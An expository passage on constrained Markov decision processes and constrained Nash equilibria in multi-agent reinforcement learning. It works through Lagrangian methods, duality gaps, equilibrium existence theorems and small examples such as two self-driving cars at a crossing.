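# Constrained Nash equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning and how to compute them

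## Safe reinforcement learning, for one agent and for several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and fine-tune language models. They often want the agent to meet other requirements as well. A wireless network should carry as much traffic as possible without exceeding its energy budget, and a walking robot should be fast but rarely fall over. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that expresses such requirements as limits and looks for the best behaviour within them.

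The theory of safe reinforcement learning is well developed for a single agent. When several agents learn in the same environment, each with its own reward and limit, the natural goal is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which every agent stays within its limit and none can do better by changing only its own policy while still staying within it. Finding such an equilibrium is much harder than solving the single-agent problem. This section starts with the single-agent theory because most multi-agent methods borrow from it, including a step that is not valid for more than one agent.

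### One agent with a budget

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, for instance the position and speed of a robot. The agent takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The environment then moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. Such a policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state and not on the time or the history.

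Rewards arrive over many steps, so the theory boils them down to one number, the expected discounted value of the policy:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

Here E is the average over all randomness, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost c(s, a) for each state and action, a total J_c(π) that adds up costs in the same way as rewards, and a limit d. The problem is then to

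maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Some authors instead require a second reward to stay at or above a minimum, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

The cost can represent energy, money or danger. If it is 1 when the agent enters a failure state it cannot leave, and 0 otherwise, then J_c(π) is essentially the discounted probability of failure (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some bad runs. A requirement that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque on a motor, therefore needs other methods.

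The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) discusses why one might set a limit instead of including a penalty in a single reward function, and lists ways in which a limit changes the problem. Without limits, there is always a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state, but with a limit, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

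In the post's example, the best policy can randomise, and it depends on where the agent is likely to start. There are two states, Left and Right, and for simplicity only the first step counts. An agent in Right earns 1 on the main reward and 1 on a second reward, whose average must not drop below 0. An agent in Left can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Starts in Right can therefore offset moves out of Left. If the agent starts in Left 75% of the time, its best policy in that state is to stay with probability 2/3. If it always starts in Left, nothing offsets the moves, so it must always stay.

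One could insist on policies that never randomise, since a decision made at random is hard to defend. But in the same post's analysis, the resulting loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy, and checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

### Putting a price on the cost

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

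L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, and what remains is the discounted sum of r − λc. Finding the best policy at a given price is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward, and any standard algorithm will do.

The method alternates two steps:

1. Improve the policy π for the reward r − λc.
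2. Measure the cost and change the price: λ becomes λ + η(J_c(π) − d), or zero if that number is negative. Here η is a small step size.

The multiplier, which sets the penalty for cost, rises when the agent exceeds its cost limit and falls when the agent stays below it. This is a primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual variable. In the deep-learning version that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, one neural network holds the policy, two others estimate future reward and future cost, and the multiplier changes alongside them. The method is simple to build, but the agent may break the limit during training while the multiplier is still too low. Constrained policy optimisation, a 2017 algorithm, reduces that problem by keeping each new policy close to the last one, which bounds how far any single update can overshoot the limit.

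Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given multiplier λ ≥ 0. A policy that respects the limit has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Therefore g(λ) is never below the true optimum of the constrained problem. Updating λ as in step 2 searches for the lowest point of g. If that lowest point equals the true optimum, strong duality holds. If it is higher, the difference is the duality gap, and the method is searching for a value that no permitted policy can reach.

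### Why pricing works for one agent

The gap is not obviously zero, because the usual guarantee requires a concave problem and J_r(π) is not concave in π. The probabilities of successive actions multiply along a run, so averaging two policies state by state can produce a policy that visits the states in quite different proportions from either.

A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, in expectation, the agent visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

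ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These numbers are non-negative and sum to 1. The value of the policy is now a weighted sum, J_r(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), and the cost has the same form with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ. The only other condition is that the visits must be consistent with how the environment moves. For every state s',

Σ_a ρ(s', a) = (1 − γ) μ(s') + γ Σ_(s,a) P(s'|s, a) ρ(s, a),

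where μ(s') is the probability of starting in s'. In words, visits to a state consist of starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. This condition is linear too. To get back from ρ to a policy, one divides: π(a|s) is ρ(s, a) as a share of all visits to s. Every policy, even one that uses the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, so memory buys the agent nothing.

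The CMDP is now a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and strong duality holds for any linear program that has a solution. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the result for continuous states and actions as well. They average the occupancy measures of the best policy for a small budget and the best policy for a larger one. The average belongs to some policy whose cost and reward are each halfway between those of the original two. The curve of best achievable reward against budget therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. So at any budget there is a line that touches the curve from above, and its slope is the correct multiplier λ, which measures how much extra reward a small increase in the budget would allow.

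The proof needs bounded rewards and strict feasibility (Slater's condition), which for one agent means that some policy has a cost strictly below d. Paternain and colleagues also considered policies represented by neural networks rather than arbitrary rules. If a network can approximate any policy to within an error ε in every state, the occupancy measures of the policy and its approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so using a network loses little when ε is small.

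The argument requires a fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies an agent that must plan for the worst case because it does not know the transition probabilities exactly. The paper gives a small example with a duality gap, which disappears when the upper and lower bounds on the unknown probability coincide. The gap arises even with only one agent because the environment it must plan for can change with its own policy.

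### Go or Wait

The smallest useful CMDP has one state and two actions. "Go" earns 1 and costs 1. "Wait" earns 0 and costs 0. The budget is 0.1 per step. (It is simplest to work with averages per step, which just means multiplying every total by 1 − γ.)

Let x be the probability of Go. The reward is x, the cost is x, and the limit is x ≤ 0.1, so the best policy goes 10% of the time and earns 0.1. Always going overspends tenfold, and always waiting earns nothing. The Lagrangian is

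L(x, λ) = x − λ(x − 0.1) = (1 − λ)x + 0.1λ.

When λ < 1, the agent does best to always go, and g(λ) = 1 − 0.9λ. When λ > 1, it does best to always wait, and g(λ) = 0.1λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where g reaches its minimum of 0.1. This equals the true optimum, so strong duality holds and the correct multiplier is 1.

But at λ = 1 the first term vanishes and L equals 0.1 for every x. The penalty of 1 for each Go cancels its reward, so the agent is indifferent between going always, never, or 10% of the time. The correct multiplier therefore gives the correct value but does not determine the policy.

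Suppose the two-step method starts at λ = 0 with step size η = 0.1, and the agent switches to the best policy each round. At first the agent goes every round and exceeds the limit by 0.9, so λ rises by 0.09 per round until it reaches 1.08 after twelve rounds. The agent then waits, which puts it 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by only 0.01 per round. After nine rounds of waiting (including one at exactly λ = 1, where we let it wait), λ is 0.99, the agent goes once, and λ returns to 1.08. From then on, the agent repeats a cycle of one Go and nine Waits. It goes exactly 10% of the time, as it should, but it never uses the policy "go with probability 0.1" in any round.

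Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a less artificial task. An agent moves between a base and two regions, must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise be at the base. Flipping a fair coin between the two moves available in each place solves the problem, but no fixed pair of multipliers makes that policy the only optimal one. When both multipliers are 1, every policy is equally good, and at other values the agent either stays in one region forever or spends as much time as it can at the base. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the run as a whole still meets the constraints if the multiplier updates never stop, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They propose giving the multipliers to the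 policy as an extra input and continuing to update them after training, so that they record how far behind the agent is on each requirement.

Stopping training and deploying a single policy is harder, because many of the older guarantees cover only a mixture, in which one stores every policy from training and draws one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this can be dangerous, since the drawn policy may violate the limit badly. In the Go and Wait example, a mixture of 10% "always go" and 90% "always wait" stays within budget on average, but one user in ten gets an agent that uses ten times its budget.

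Their remedy is an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the Go/Wait example, at λ = 1 and for x near 0.1, the quantity to maximise becomes 0.1 − (κ/2)(x − 0.1)², where κ sets the strength of the penalty. This has a single peak at x = 0.1. A second remedy is a small bonus for randomness, of strength τ, which makes the best policy unique for each value of the multiplier λ. The odds of going, x/(1 − x), become e^((1 − λ)/τ), so with τ = 0.1 the agent goes 10% of the time only when λ is about 1.22. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, combined such a bonus with a slight pull of the multiplier towards zero. They tested it on a problem very similar to Go/Wait, with two actions and a best policy of 30% and 70%. An earlier primal-dual method kept oscillating over 1,000 iterations, while theirs settled down. For problems with finitely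 many states, they also proved that the last policy, and not just an average, comes within ε of the optimum and of the limit after roughly 1/ε^3.5 updates.

So the single-agent problem is solved in principle, and the practical trouble with it is now mostly a matter of speed and stability.

### Several agents

A Markov game extends the model to n agents that share an environment. At each step, every agent i picks an action a_i. The next state and each agent's reward r_i depend on all the actions together. In a constrained Markov game, each agent also has costs and limits on them. The value to agent i is J_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies.

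In a cooperative game all agents share one reward, so the team can be treated as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions. But the set of joint actions can be very large: ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million. The single agent's solution may also require the team members to coordinate their random choices, whereas agents that act separately randomize independently. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) points to this difference in explaining why strong duality can fail with several agents.

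A game is non-cooperative when each agent has its own reward and chooses its own policy, and nobody can impose a joint plan. The agents need not be hostile to each other. Kushwaha and colleagues mention self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no common goal but are all meant to avoid crashes, and trading firms that compete while each tries to avoid bankruptcy.

In such a game there is usually no set of policies that is best for everyone at once, so the theory asks for stability instead. A best response is the policy that gives agent i the highest value while the others' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each one is a best response to the rest:

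J_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ) ≥ J_i(π_i', π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i'.

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Against such an opponent, every strategy earns zero on average, so a player gains nothing by changing strategy. Its only reason to keep to thirds is that the opponent could exploit anything else. The agent is likewise indifferent between Go and Wait because the Lagrangian is a game between an agent that picks the policy and an opponent that picks the Lagrange multiplier.

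When the other agents' policies are fixed, finding an agent's best response is a single-agent problem, because one can average over the others' actions and treat them as part of the environment. If the agent has a limit on its cost, the problem is a CMDP, so the linear program, the Lagrange multiplier and the zero duality gap apply. But the CMDP's transition probabilities, rewards and costs depend on the other agents' policies, so they can change when another agent learns. A policy that satisfied the agent's cost limit may then violate it, even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

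Kushwaha and colleagues consider this an open problem in the field. They suggest that agents might take turns responding to one another, or that each might have its own Lagrange multiplier, but they call the algorithms for both approaches "not well-developed". They also say that an agent may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up too much reward if others behave recklessly. If each agent has its own CMDP, which includes the others' behaviour, what should count as a solution, and how can the agents find it?

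## What a constrained Nash equilibrium is: two drivers at a crossing

Two self-driving cars from different manufacturers reach a crossing at the same moment, on different roads. Each can go or wait. The program steering the first car, driver 1, goes with probability p, and driver 2 goes with probability q. They cannot communicate, so they choose independently. Going earns 1 and waiting earns 0, which means that driver 1 earns p on average and driver 2 earns q. If both go they collide, and this happens with probability pq. Driver 1 tolerates a collision risk of at most 0.1, while driver 2 tolerates 0.3. (Real limits would be far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.)

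This is a constrained Markov game with one state and one step. The limits are coupled constraints, because each driver's cost also depends on what the other does. If driver 2 always goes, driver 1 faces the Go or Wait problem with a budget of 0.1, and should go 10% of the time. If driver 2 goes only 10% of the time, driver 1 can always go.

At a constrained Nash equilibrium, neither driver can do better by switching to another permitted policy. The difficulty is deciding which switches to permit. Suppose p = 1 and q = 0.1, so that the risk is 0.1. Driver 2 would like to raise q to 0.3, which would keep the risk within its own tolerance but push it far over driver 1's limit. The definition of equilibrium has to specify whether driver 2 may do this.

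### Two definitions

Let C_i(π) be the expected discounted cost to agent i when the agents use the policies π = (π_1, …, π_n), and let d_i be its limit. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a set of policies π* that meets two conditions. The first is that everyone is within their limit:

C_i(π*) ≤ d_i for every agent i.

The second is that no agent i can gain by a permitted change of its own policy:

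J_i(π*) ≥ J_i(π_i', π*₋ᵢ) for every permitted π_i'.

The two readings differ only in what "permitted" means:

- Own constraints: π_i' is permitted if C_i(π_i', π*₋ᵢ) ≤ d_i.
- Shared constraint: π_i' is permitted if C_j(π_i', π*₋ᵢ) ≤ d_j for every agent j.

Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008) give each agent its own constraints in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) use a shared constraint in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where two opponents draw on one budget and either may change its policy only if their combined use stays within it. Names for this distinction vary. For example, Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, call constraints "playerwise"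 when each agent has its own and "common" when all agents have the same ones.

If all agents have the same costs and limits, the two readings are equivalent. Otherwise, an agent that can ignore the others' limits has more changes to choose from, so every equilibrium under own constraints is also an equilibrium under the shared reading, but the reverse does not hold.

The permitted changes must include random policies. In a game without limits, checking non-random policies is enough, because an agent that gains by randomising gains at least as much from one of the actions it randomises over. With limits, it is not enough. Suppose driver 2 always goes and driver 1 always waits. Driver 1's only non-random alternative is to always go, which breaks its limit, so a check of non-random policies would accept this as an equilibrium. But driver 1 could earn 0.1 by going 10% of the time, which its limit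 allows. Ni and colleagues describe the same effect for correlated equilibria, which are joint plans coordinated by a common signal. An agent still gains nothing from memory as long as the others' policies are stationary.

Ganzfried's "safe equilibrium", which Kushwaha and colleagues mention, differs from a constrained Nash equilibrium despite the similar name. It protects a player against opponents who may act irrationally and involves no limits on costs.

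### Who yields

When each driver has its own constraint, driver 1 goes as often as its limit allows, so its best response is p = min(1, 0.1/q). Driver 2's is q = min(1, 0.3/p). Both equations must hold at an equilibrium. If p and q were both below 1, the first equation would give pq = 0.1 and the second pq = 0.3, which is impossible. If p = 1, driver 2 goes with probability 0.3, and the risk of 0.3 breaks driver 1's limit. So q must be 1, and driver 1's best response is p = 0.1. Driver 2 cannot do better, because it already always goes and the risk of 0.1 is within its limit of 0.3.

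So the only equilibrium is p = 0.1, q = 1. Driver 1, the more careful one, yields nine times out of ten, and driver 2 never yields. Only the order of the tolerances matters, so the result would be the same if driver 2 tolerated a collision risk of 0.11. If driver 2 tolerated 0.05, the roles would switch, with driver 1 always going and driver 2 going 5% of the time. The collision risk always equals the lower of the two tolerances, but the driver with that tolerance does all the yielding. This is a drawback in a safety rule, because a manufacturer gains by making its cars slightly less careful than its competitor's.

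Now suppose that both drivers must respect both limits, which amounts to pq ≤ 0.1. The best responses become p = min(1, 0.1/q) and q = min(1, 0.1/p), and every point with pq = 0.1 satisfies both. There are no other equilibria, because at any lower risk at least one driver could go more often. The equilibria form a curve that runs from p = 0.1, q = 1 through p = q ≈ 0.32 to p = 1, q = 0.1. Of these, only p = 0.1, q = 1 is an equilibrium under own constraints. The drivers' total reward is 1.1 at either end of the curve and lowest at the even split, where it is about 0.63. A later section covers how the agents might choose among such equilibria.

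The shared reading also needs someone to enforce it. At p = 1, q = 0.1, driver 2 could triple its reward without exceeding its own tolerance, so only an outside rule, such as a traffic law, stops it. *Justification of Constrained Game Equilibrium Models* (2014) argues more generally that when joint limits bind, non-cooperative play cannot bring about the equilibrium without some additional regulation.

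Which reading is right depends on the problem being modelled. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, mention an audio application that tries to lose as little data as possible while keeping its delay below a maximum. Other users' traffic affects the delay, but the maximum is the application's own requirement, and other users don't have to help meet it. Ni and colleagues' examples of common limits include a cap on greenhouse gas emissions, which applies to all countries at once.

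### From economics to Markov games

Economists studied this kind of equilibrium long before anyone applied it to learning agents. In 1952, Gérard Debreu introduced what he called a generalized N-person game, in which the choices open to each player depend on what the others choose. He proved that an equilibrium exists under two main conditions. Each player's set of permitted choices must be non-empty and convex and must change continuously with the others' choices. Each player's payoff must be continuous, and quasi-concave in the player's own choice (roughly, it has a single peak). Two years later, Debreu and Kenneth Arrow used this result to prove that a market economy can have prices at which supply meets demand. In their model, an extra player sets the prices, which determine what each consumer can afford.

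In J. B. Rosen's 1965 paper on concave games, the players share one constraint, which is that their joint choice must lie in a given set. Rosen proved that an equilibrium exists if this set is convex, closed and bounded and each player's payoff is continuous and concave in its own choice. Equilibria of such static games are usually called generalized Nash equilibria.

Debreu's theorem applies to the crossing game because, given q, driver 1 can choose any p between 0 and min(1, 0.1/q), and the upper end of that interval varies continuously with q. Rosen's theorem does not apply, because the set of joint choices with pq ≤ 0.1 is not convex. The set contains p = 0.1, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 0.1, but not their midpoint, p = q = 0.55, where the risk is about 0.3. Joint feasible sets are often non-convex in Markov games too, because expected costs there involve products of different agents' probabilities.

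Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz extended the idea to Markov games in 2000, with own constraints. In *Constrained Games*, Altman and Solan (2009) argue that defining an equilibrium requires specifying how each player values the others meeting their limits, as well as the rewards and limits themselves. They study three such attitudes and find completely different equilibrium behaviour under each. For a general class of stochastic games, they then focus on players who are indifferent to whether the others meet their limits, which is the own-constraints reading.

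In a variant of the crossing game, driver 2's attitude to driver 1's limit determines whether an equilibrium exists, even with the same rewards and limits. Suppose driver 1 needs q, the probability that driver 2 goes, to be at most 0.1, and driver 2 earns nothing whether it goes or waits. If driver 2 is indifferent to driver 1's limit, any q up to 0.1 gives an equilibrium. If driver 2 is hostile and wants the limit broken, it will go more often, and there is no equilibrium.

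### When no equilibrium exists

An equilibrium may not exist even when neither driver is trying to harm the other. Suppose driver 1's cost is q, the probability that driver 2 goes, and its limit is 0.1. Driver 2 earns 1 for going and has no limit, so it always goes. Driver 1's cost is then 1 whatever it does, so there is no equilibrium, because an equilibrium must keep every agent within its limit. If driver 2 must also respect driver 1's limit, there is an equilibrium in which driver 2 goes 10% of the time and driver 1 always goes.

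Existence theorems for own constraints exclude such cases by assuming strict feasibility, also known as the Slater condition. This means that each agent has some policy that keeps all its costs strictly below their limits, whatever policies the others use. The original crossing game satisfies this condition because a driver that waits has no collision risk. Ni and colleagues object that the condition is often unrealistic in traffic, since it requires that every vehicle can avoid collisions regardless of what the others do. A car in a motorway queue, for example, cannot stop the car behind from running into it.

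The condition matters only for costs that other agents influence. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) drops it for a player whose limits depend on that player's strategy alone. Some games that violate the condition still have an equilibrium. For example, if driver 2 lost money by going, it would always wait, and driver 1 could stay within its limit even though it could not do so against a driver that went. But Ni and colleagues show that the theorem does not hold without the condition, using a game with two players and two actions each that does not have even a correlated equilibrium.

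Strict feasibility has two versions. In the usual one, an agent may use a different safe policy against each combination of the others' policies. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) attributes this version to Altman and Shwartz. In the stronger, uniform version, which Altman and colleagues assume, a single policy must be safe against every combination. Suppose driver 1's probability of going, p, must be within 0.1 of driver 2's, q. The usual version holds because driver 1 can always set p equal to q, which leaves room to spare, but the uniform version fails because no single p is within 0.1 of every q. The label "strong Slater condition" is ambiguous, since Altman and colleagues use it for the uniform version and Ni and colleagues use it for one in which the safe response may vary.

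### Why there must be room to spare

A constrained equilibrium may not exist if an agent can only just meet its limit, as another variant of the game shows. Suppose driver 1 tolerates no collision risk, and driver 2 is a pursuer that wants to be in the crossing at the same time as driver 1. The pursuer gains 0.5 by going when driver 1 goes, loses 0.5 by going when driver 1 waits, and has no limit. Driver 1 can always meet its limit by waiting, but it can never bring its risk below the limit.

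If q is above zero, driver 1 must always wait, and the pursuer then prefers q = 0. If q is zero, driver 1 can always go safely, and the pursuer then prefers q = 1. There is no equilibrium because driver 1's best response jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as q rises above zero.

A tolerance of 0.1 removes the jump. Driver 1 now goes with probability min(1, 0.1/q), which falls gradually as q rises, and there is an equilibrium at p = 0.5, q = 0.2. Driver 1 can go half the time because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, equal to the tolerance, and when driver 1 does so, the pursuer's gains and losses cancel.

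### The existence theorem

Altman and Shwartz considered games with finitely many states and actions, in which every agent sees the current state and all past actions. They proved that under strict feasibility in its usual form, there is a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. For discounted costs, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Fix the other agents' stationary policies. Agent i then faces a CMDP, which it can solve as a linear program over occupancy measures. The best solutions form a set that is convex and closed, and strict feasibility ensures that it is not empty.
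2. Let the others' policies vary. If they approach some final policies, and agent i's best responses approach some final response, then the final response is a best response to the final policies.
3. Combine the agents. Take any combination of occupancy measures, one for each agent, and map it to the set of all combinations of best responses to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps with the properties in steps 1 and 2, and guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best responses.
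4. Recover each agent's policy from its occupancy measure by division. Each policy is a best response to the rest, so together they form a constrained Nash equilibrium.

Step 2 requires the agents to have room to spare. Suppose agent i's final response were not the best one, so that some other permitted policy did better against the final policies. We can mix that policy's occupancy measure with a small share of an occupancy measure whose costs are strictly below the limits. If the share is small enough, the mixture still does better than the final response, and its costs are also strictly below the limits. It therefore stays within the limits when the other agents' policies are only close to the final ones. But then it would beat agent i's best responses to those policies, which is a contradiction.

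Step 2 fails in the pursuer game. Driver 1's best response is p = 0 when q is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, but p = 1 when q is 0. Altman and colleagues note that without strict feasibility the step can fail even for a single agent, whose limits or costs may also vary.

With several agents, the occupancy measures that agent i can achieve depend on the other agents' policies, because those agents also influence how the state changes. But Kakutani's theorem needs a fixed set. As Jaśkiewicz and Nowak explain, the proof therefore uses the set of all probability distributions over agent i's state and action pairs, whether achievable or not. The equations in the linear program then ensure that the fixed point consists of genuine occupancy measures.

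Altman and colleagues adapted the proof to agents that each have a private state. Their example is a group of mobile phones that transmit to the same base station. Each phone knows the state of its own radio channel, its signal interferes with the others', and it tries to send as much information as possible within a limit on its average power. The costs are long-run averages instead of discounted sums, so the theorem also requires each phone's state to settle into a single long-run pattern under any stationary policy. They also assume that agents do not observe their own costs, which would reveal information about the others' states and actions. Altman and colleagues also showed that every stationary equilibrium in their model corresponds to a fixed point of this kind, so finding these equilibria is the same as finding the fixed points.

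### A shared limit needs less

Under a shared constraint, it is simpler to show that an equilibrium exists if the game has a potential function, a single function whose change equals the change in any agent's value when that agent alone changes policy. In *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, Das and Eksin (2024) study games with limits on the joint policy, all of which must still hold after any agent changes its policy. The joint policies within the limits form a closed and bounded set. If this set is not empty and the potential function is continuous, the function has a maximum on it. At the maximum, no agent can gain by a permitted change, because its gain would raise the potential further. This argument does not require strict feasibility. If the potential function is accurate only to within an error α, the same reasoning gives a joint policy from which no agent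 can gain more than α by a permitted change.

The crossing game has the potential function p + q. With pq ≤ 0.1, this function is largest at p = 0.1, q = 1 and at p = 1, q = 0.1, and both points are equilibria under the shared reading. However, maximizing the potential function misses the equilibria between these points, and the method does not carry over to own constraints. At p = 1, q = 0.1, driver 2 can raise q to 0.3 without breaking its own limit, which moves the pair outside the set pq ≤ 0.1 over which p + q was maximized.

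Ni and colleagues prove, without assuming a potential function, that when all agents have the same limits, a correlated equilibrium exists under a much weaker condition than strict feasibility. They conclude that the strong condition comes from giving each player its own limits.

### Larger state spaces

Many applications have infinitely many states. A queue has no maximum length, and the position of a car varies continuously. Kakutani's theorem and its generalisations require a compact set, but the set of all probability distributions over infinitely many states is not compact. For example, a sequence of distributions can shift all its probability to longer and longer queues, so that no probability distribution is its limit.

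When the states can be listed, as queue lengths can, earlier authors approximated the game with finite-state games. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021) instead constructed a suitable compact set for each agent and applied the fixed-point argument directly. Their theorem allows costs without an upper bound, such as a waiting cost that grows with the queue, provided that the distant future and very large costs contribute little to the discounted total under every policy. The theorem still assumes strict feasibility.

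For continuous states there is no such general theorem. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, point out that a known game without constraints has no stationary equilibrium and that the example carries over to constrained games. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved existence, again under strict feasibility, for a restricted class of games in which the agents' separate contributions to rewards, costs and transition probabilities are added together. This restriction is severe for safety problems. For instance, the collision cost at the crossing arises only when both drivers go, so it can't be split into a sum of one part from each driver.

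The other response is to accept an approximation. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) proved that, for any ε > 0, there are stationary policies that exceed each limit by at most ε and from which no agent can gain more than ε by switching to a policy that meets its own limits exactly. The theorem requires certain continuity conditions, and each agent must be able to meet its limits, though it needs no room to spare. The pursuer game has no exact equilibrium, but p = 0.5 and q = 2ε give an approximate one with a collision risk of ε. Driver 1 could meet its limit of zero exactly only by always waiting, which would lower its reward, and the pursuer is indifferent, so neither can gain by such a change. Whether the approximation is acceptable depends on the limit. Going slightly over an energy budget is usually harmless, but a driver with a collision limit of zero presumably won't accept any risk.

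Researchers have since used similar tools for other kinds of games. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) applies the own-constraints definition and strict feasibility to games in which rewards and costs add up without discounting. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* covers games in which agents are uncertain about the environment. Computing an exact equilibrium is intractable in that setting, so the paper relaxes the problem and uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that the relaxed version has a solution.

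Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no practical way to find it. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023) observes that, even for static games, the efficient algorithms for generalized Nash equilibria rely on very restrictive assumptions, stronger than those needed to compute ordinary Nash equilibria efficiently.

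## Why the single-agent method fails: a two-by-two game

The single-agent method of subtracting a weighted cost from the reward can fail to find a constrained Nash equilibrium, even in games with a potential function and a shared constraint, where it looks most promising. Alatur and colleagues proved that such a game still has a potential function after the same weighted cost is subtracted from every agent's reward, and efficient learning algorithms exist for potential games without constraints. But they also found a tiny game in which no weight leads the agents to the best permitted policies, and the best available weight can lead them to violate the constraint.

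### The game

Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, once. They receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 4 |

The cost is 1 if both agents choose action 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2. Both agents have the same cost and limit, so the own-constraints and shared readings are equivalent here. The agents cannot communicate, and each randomises independently.

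Let x and y be the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 choose action 2. Averaging over the four outcomes gives

reward = 3 − x − y + 3xy, cost = xy.

For a given cost xy, the reward is highest when x + y is smallest, which happens when x = y. If both equal s, the reward is 3 − 2s + 3s², and the limit requires s² ≤ 1/2. As s increases from 0, the reward falls and then rises, so its highest permitted value is at one end of the range. The reward is 3 at s = 0 and 4.5 − √2 ≈ 3.09 at s = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, so the constrained optimum is x = y = √(1/2).

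The optimum is a constrained Nash equilibrium, but there are others. An agent gains by choosing action 2 more often whenever the other agent chooses it more than a third of the time. Every pair with xy = 1/2 is therefore an equilibrium, from x = 1, y = 1/2 to x = 1/2, y = 1. Two other equilibria are x = y = 0, where the reward is 3, and x = y = 1/3, where both agents are indifferent and the reward is about 2.67.

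### The best price

The Lagrangian is

L = 3 − x − y + 3xy + λ(1/2 − xy).

L is linear in x for a fixed y and linear in y for a fixed x, so it always reaches its maximum at a point where neither agent randomises. If both always choose action 1, L = 3 + λ/2. If both always choose action 2, L = 4 − λ/2. If they choose different actions, L = 2 + λ/2, which is always less than 3 + λ/2. The dual function g(λ) is therefore the larger of 3 + λ/2 and 4 − λ/2. It is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. The true optimum is about 3.09, so the duality gap is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

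In the Go or Wait problem, the correct Lagrange multiplier made the agent indifferent between all policies, including the right one. In this game, a multiplier of 1 leaves the agents indifferent between only two joint policies. In one, both always choose action 1, stay within the limit and earn 3. In the other, both always choose action 2 and incur a cost of 1, twice the limit. Both joint policies have a higher Lagrangian than the best permitted pair, which reaches only 3.09 at this multiplier. Changing the multiplier does not help, because a pair that never randomises always has the highest Lagrangian.

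Suppose the agents run the two-step method from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, and choose the best joint policy in each round. At first both choose action 2, which exceeds the limit by 1/2, so λ rises by 0.05 per round until it reaches 1. From then on (if ties go to action 1) they alternate between both choosing action 1 and both choosing action 2. Over these rounds, the training log shows an average cost of 1/2, exactly at the limit, and an average reward of 3.5, more than any permitted pair of independent policies can earn. But stopping training in half of these rounds would leave the agents with a policy that exceeds the limit. If each agent instead averages its own policy over these rounds, each independently chooses action 2 half the time, and they earn 2.75 on average, less than they would get by always choosing action 1.

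Alatur and colleagues saw the same failure in a larger task. Two agents cross a four-by-four grid to reach a target, and the expected number of collisions must stay below 0.1. When a penalty on collisions replaces this constraint, one of the solutions makes the agents collide every time.

### What a shared coin is worth

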